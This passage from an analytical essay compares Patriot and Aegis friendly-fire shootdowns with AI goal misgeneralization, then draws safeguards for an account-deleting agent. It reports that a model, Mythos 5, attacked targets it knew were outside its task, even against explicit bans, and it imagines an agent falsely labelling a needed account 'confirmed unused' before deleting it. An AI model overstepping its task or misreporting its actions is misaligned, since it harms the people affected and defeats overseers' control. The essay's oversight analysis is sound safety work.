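One objection is that Patriot didn't learn its targeting criteria from data. Bode and Watts do write that its targeting algorithm "was trained on a data set" that wasn't specific enough, which would make Patriot much more like a modern recogniser. But they are describing a finding by the British board, and the Ministry of Defence summary refers to criteria "programmed into the Patriot computer". Americans for Responsible Innovation also class Patriot and Aegis as ordinary IF-THEN software, whose behaviour engineers can trace after an accident.

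If designers define a missile so broadly that a landing jet qualifies, they have asked for the wrong thing. The nearest equivalent in AI is a badly specified reward. So even the Tornado shootdown, the best match in the table, resembles that failure more closely than it resembles goal misgeneralization, which the argument is about.

The best reply is that the Tornado was shot down even though engineers could read the targeting rules and tests had already exposed the danger, as Jeffrey Ding notes in *Machine Failing*. If an army can leave a known danger in such rules, a company could surely miss one in an AI's goals, which nobody can read.

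That is plausible, but AI developers can run an agent through millions of simulated situations before release, while the Army could not fly millions of jets past a Patriot battery. Easier testing could make an unreadable goal safer than a readable rule, but only if the tests include the situations that matter.

### A wrong picture or a wrong goal

The Patriot crews wanted to destroy missiles and spare friendly jets. Telling them in time what they were aiming at would have prevented most of the shootdowns. In the replays of Mythos 5's attack, by contrast, the model carried on even after the researchers had given it the facts about its target.

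This objection is more serious than the one about written rules, because it applies to nearly every row of the table. But a crew's decision to fire depends on how sure it thinks it has to be, as well as on its picture of the situation, and how sure it thinks it has to be depends on what it values.

Let *p* be the chance that the object is a proper target, *B* the benefit of attacking a proper target, and *C* the harm of attacking anything else. Attacking is worthwhile on average if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means

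*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If a mistake is nine times as bad as a success is good, the crew should be more than 90 percent sure that the target is hostile before firing. Bad information gives the crew the wrong *p*, the probability that the target is hostile. But a crew can also have a reasonable *p* and fire when it is too low. The F-15 pilots in 1994 partly made this second mistake, because they had no proof that a Hind over northern Iraq was Iraqi and they had time to get some.

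The same formula shows why knowing the facts might not stop an agent from attacking. If an agent gives no weight to harm to outsiders, *C* and the bar are both zero. It can then attack even when it is certain that its target is a real person with no part in the exercise, as long as the attack helps with the task. This is one possible reading of the replays.

The shootdowns bear on how a system or its crew weighs a mistaken attack against a missed target, which is close to a goal. But military commanders set that balance in rules of engagement that lawyers and officers can debate, whereas an AI agent acquires it through training. The shootdowns don't show what balance training will produce.

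### A few cases that all went wrong

Investigators study shootdowns because an aircraft was lost, so even if the crew trusted the computer in every case they investigated, we can't infer how often trusting it leads to an accident. For that, we would also need to know how many crews trusted the computer and hit nothing they shouldn't have.

According to the Defense Science Board, the United States deployed up to 40 Patriot batteries in the 2003 war. They shared a design and a style of training, yet missiles from only two of them destroyed friendly aircraft. The shared design and training may have made such an accident likely somewhere, but they can't explain why it happened to those two batteries.

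Patriot had so few engagements that one debatable case changes its friendly-fire rate by seven percentage points. Ding says that friendly fire made up three of 12 engagements, or 25 percent, while Hawley counts two of 11, or 18 percent. Ding includes the F-16 that attacked a Patriot radar, although that battery didn't fire.

The choice of what to investigate also shapes the evidence. Ding notes that military operators usually staff the boards of inquiry and tend to avoid examining decisions by senior procurement officials. The 153-page official report on the Vincennes refers to the captain more than 70 times but never to RCA, the company that built Aegis. A reader who learns about accidents from such reports will conclude that captains cause them. Some losses, such as that of the F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, have no published explanation.

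A small, skewed sample can still show that something is possible. The Tornado shootdown proves that a crew can follow its rules, with a weapon that follows its criteria, and still kill two friendly airmen. The near misses that soldiers described to Riggs also help a little, because in those cases the system went wrong and the crew held fire. But nobody can use this sample to estimate how often such failures happen, either among Patriot crews in general or among AI agents.

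### Explanations that start with the organisation

Some researchers would say the target category is the wrong thing to examine. The Army's research laboratory began reviewing the Patriot shootdowns in 2004 at the request of a general who was worried about the crews. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* quotes his concerns about a "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation". The team ended up going through 20 years of Patriot's history and, according to Ding, warned against blaming operators too much.

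The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A system is complex if its parts can interact in ways that nobody expects, and tightly coupled if trouble in one part spreads before anyone can step in. Complexity calls for people on the spot who understand the system and are free to improvise, but tight coupling leaves no time for that, so it calls for central control and fixed procedures. An organisation can't fully have both, so sooner or later a small fault turns into a disaster, which Perrow called a "normal accident".

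Hawley accepts this label for the Patriot shootdowns, but Ding thinks it fits only one of them. The Hornet's loss probably involved an unexpected interaction between radars that worked properly on their own. The Tornado's loss did not, because testers had seen that kind of error before. Ding's distinction seems right, and it affects what to do next. Using such weapons less is the only real remedy for accidents that are bound to happen, but somebody could have fixed a fault that testers had already found.

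A rival school studies organisations that run dangerous technology with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and nuclear submarines. People in these organisations expect surprises, defer to whoever knows most, and treat small errors as warnings. Hawley writes that Patriot units didn't meet this standard in 2003 or in 2017. But Ding doubts that better crews would have been enough, because even an expert would have had little time or information to overrule what the screen showed.

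Ding's own explanation starts with how the American military buys software, years before the shooting. It has usually used the waterfall method, in which officials write the requirements, a contractor builds the system, and its users have little say until the final tests, when changing the basic design costs too much. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps in which 70 to 90 percent of the decisions that affected safety came in the earliest design stage.

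Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA who had served on warships in Vietnam, wanted the Aegis display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. He remembers "literally screaming" at his boss about it, but he lost the argument. Sailors in combat therefore had to work it out themselves by comparing altitude readings taken at different moments. In 1988 the crew of the Vincennes, which used Aegis, reported that a climbing airliner was descending.

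Another possible cause of that mistake is that Aegis gave the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to an American plane that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who asked for the altitude of the old track number would then have got the American plane's altitude. Ding points out that the designers could at least have made the system announce such a change.

He also describes the opposite failure, in which Patriot didn't stop a real attack. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. Patriot failed to intercept it because of a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they didn't treat it as urgent because they doubted that anyone would leave the computer on for so long without restarting it. The condition that changed in this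 case was the number of hours since the last restart.

The weak point in Ding's theory is its comparison of waterfall software with software developed in other ways. If the American military bought nearly all its software by the waterfall method, nearly all its software accidents will involve waterfall software, whether or not the method is to blame. Ding offers a contrasting case, a flight-planning tool that an Air Force software team developed in constant contact with its users. The tool struggled with the number of flights during the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, and the team fixed it within 12 hours. But this was one mission, as he acknowledges, and a planning tool stalling is very different from a missile battery picking the wrong target.

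Bode and Watts argue that human control over air defences has become "meaningless" in many situations. A person still presses the button or holds a veto, but has only seconds to decide, can't tell how the computer reached its answer, and knows too little about the wider situation to doubt it. This has been true for decades, and Bode and Watts think governments have come to treat it as normal without ever saying so. In their view, real control requires an operator who understands how the system picks targets and where it is weak, knows the surrounding situation, and is able to question the system's answer.

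This describes the Tornado's crew well but fits the Vincennes badly, because the captain there had four minutes and a computer that was right. Control was not always empty in 2003 either. If Riggs's sources are correct, the officers who spared the second Hornet had time, a way to check and a reason to be suspicious, which are roughly the conditions Bode and Watts set out.

Even with these explanations, the category still helps explain the Tornado shootdown. The British minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. If the accident needed a dead transponder, broad criteria and a crew with orders to fire early, removing any one of them would have prevented it, and there is no sensible way to assign each a percentage of the explanation. The organisation explains more in the Gettysburg's case, since a crew that had practised with its carrier and knew its equipment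 was failing might well have held fire.

### The friendly fire that did not happen

Automation may also have saved friendly aircraft, but nobody investigates when a computer correctly identifies an aircraft as friendly and it lands safely. The Defense Science Board's published summary gives no estimate of how many friendly aircraft Patriot crews would have shot down without automatic identification.

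Whether Patriot's automation reduced friendly-fire losses depends on how often crews working by hand would have shot down coalition aircraft. If they had shot down one in 10,000 of the 41,000 coalition flights, they would have destroyed about four aircraft, two more than were lost with the automation. If their rate had been one in 100,000, they would probably have destroyed none, and the automation would have caused two losses. The public record doesn't show which rate is closer to the truth. On the Vincennes, however, 290 people would have lived if the crew had relied on the computer.

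This is a good objection to using the shootdowns to argue for less automation. It is weaker against the narrower claim about supervision, because a system can save more aircraft than it destroys and still have a fault that its crew could have caught with better information.

### What carries over to an agent that deletes accounts

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to delete "unused" computer accounts. In a trial at head office, the agent treats an account as unused if it has no recorded login for 90 days, and every account it picks belongs to somebody who has left the company. The company then uses the agent at all its offices, where 200 accounts meet that test. Five of them are still needed. Three belong to people on parental leave, one is for emergencies, and one runs a quarterly payroll report without recording a login.

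The agent reads every record correctly but, as with the Tornado, a category that was safe in one setting is unsafe in another.

The agent's plan should state the feature it uses, "no recorded login for 90 days", beside the feature it is meant to identify, "nobody needs this account". A manager who sees them together has a fair chance of realizing that someone on parental leave could fit the first description but not the second. The British board made much the same comparison between Patriot's criteria and the missiles Iraq was known to have, but only after two men had died. Nobody seems to have tested whether writing down both features in advance prevents accidents. Doing so also helps only if the agent uses the feature it states, which the trading simulations give some reason to doubt.

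A missing login, like a missing IFF reply, should start an inquiry. Deleting the account should require positive evidence, such as a staff record showing that the owner has left and a check that no scheduled job depends on the account. The Gettysburg's crew showed how badly identifying aircraft by elimination can go once the signs that mark friendly ones become unreliable.

This lesson suits an office better than a warship, because a ship that waits for proof may be hit, while the company only pays for some accounts a little longer. If removing an unneeded account saves $20 and deleting a needed one costs $2,000, then by the formula above the agent should be 99 percent sure before it deletes anything. Only 195 of the 200 idle accounts, or 97.5 percent, are unneeded, so deleting all 200 would save $3,900 and cost $10,000.

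The company can also limit the damage from a mistake by suspending accounts before deleting them. During a 30-day suspension, the emergency account's owner would probably call only if there was an emergency, and the company might not miss the payroll account until the end of the quarter. So the suspension has to last longer than the longest normal gap between uses.

**Tests should include cases where the feature and the meaning differ.** The head-office trial was useless for this because it had no such cases. A larger random check might miss them too. If someone checks 20 of the 200 idle accounts at random, there is a 59 percent chance of missing all five that are needed. The testers should deliberately include the accounts of people on leave, emergency accounts and accounts used for quarterly jobs. They should also include accounts that look active but are no longer needed, such as a former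 employee's account whose email is still being checked by an old phone.

This lesson has the best evidence of the five, because some of it comes from trained agents. Moving the coin in a small share of CoinRun's training levels largely stopped the agent from ignoring it, and minimax regret is an attempt to find such levels automatically. The military evidence also supports the lesson. Ding cites government auditors who found that Aegis crews could work out the direction, timing and type of the test threats in advance. Passing such a test doesn't show that a crew can tell an attacker from an airliner.

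**The supervisor needs independent information and time.** If the manager who approves the deletions sees only the date of each last login, she has the same evidence as the agent and will reach the same conclusion. She needs the leave calendar, or a reply from somebody in the account owner's department. The Patriot batteries that confirmed each other's false missile had the same problem. The crew that shot down Malaysia Airlines flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people, may have had it too. Bode and Watts report that the crew's launcher was operating without the command vehicle and large search radar that normally go with it.

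Giving people more time to decide does little if they lack the information to judge whether the machine is right. Americans for Responsible Innovation want Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon kills, with exceptions for urgent defence. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute, by the British estimate. If the manager spent five seconds on each account, she could approve all 200 in under 17 minutes and still get the same five wrong. The evidence for this comes mostly from accident reports, along with experiments in which people did better when they could check the machine's advice themselves.

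**A safeguard should show when it has failed.** Suppose the connection drops while the agent is looking up each owner in the staff database. If the software treats an empty answer as "no such employee", everybody will appear to have left the company. This is the same kind of fault as the Gettysburg's. The check should return "unknown" and the agent should stop. The company can also plant a test account that belongs to a current employee. If the check fails to recognise that employee, nobody should trust its results for the others.

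Common sense and two well-documented accidents, those involving the Tornado and the Gettysburg, strongly support such warnings, but we can't tell from them how many accidents the warnings would prevent.

All five measures rely on the agent leaving the payroll account alone once it knows what the account is for. Mythos 5 often wrote that its attack was outside the task and attacked anyway. An office agent with that flaw could know about the payroll report, write "confirmed unused" beside the account and delete it to finish the list. Telling it not to do this would help, but even an explicit ban didn't always stop Mythos 5 in the replays. The company would do better not to give the agent permission to delete anything. The agent could propose a list, and a separate program could delete the accounts after checking the staff records itself and getting a person's approval that the agent can't enter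 itself.
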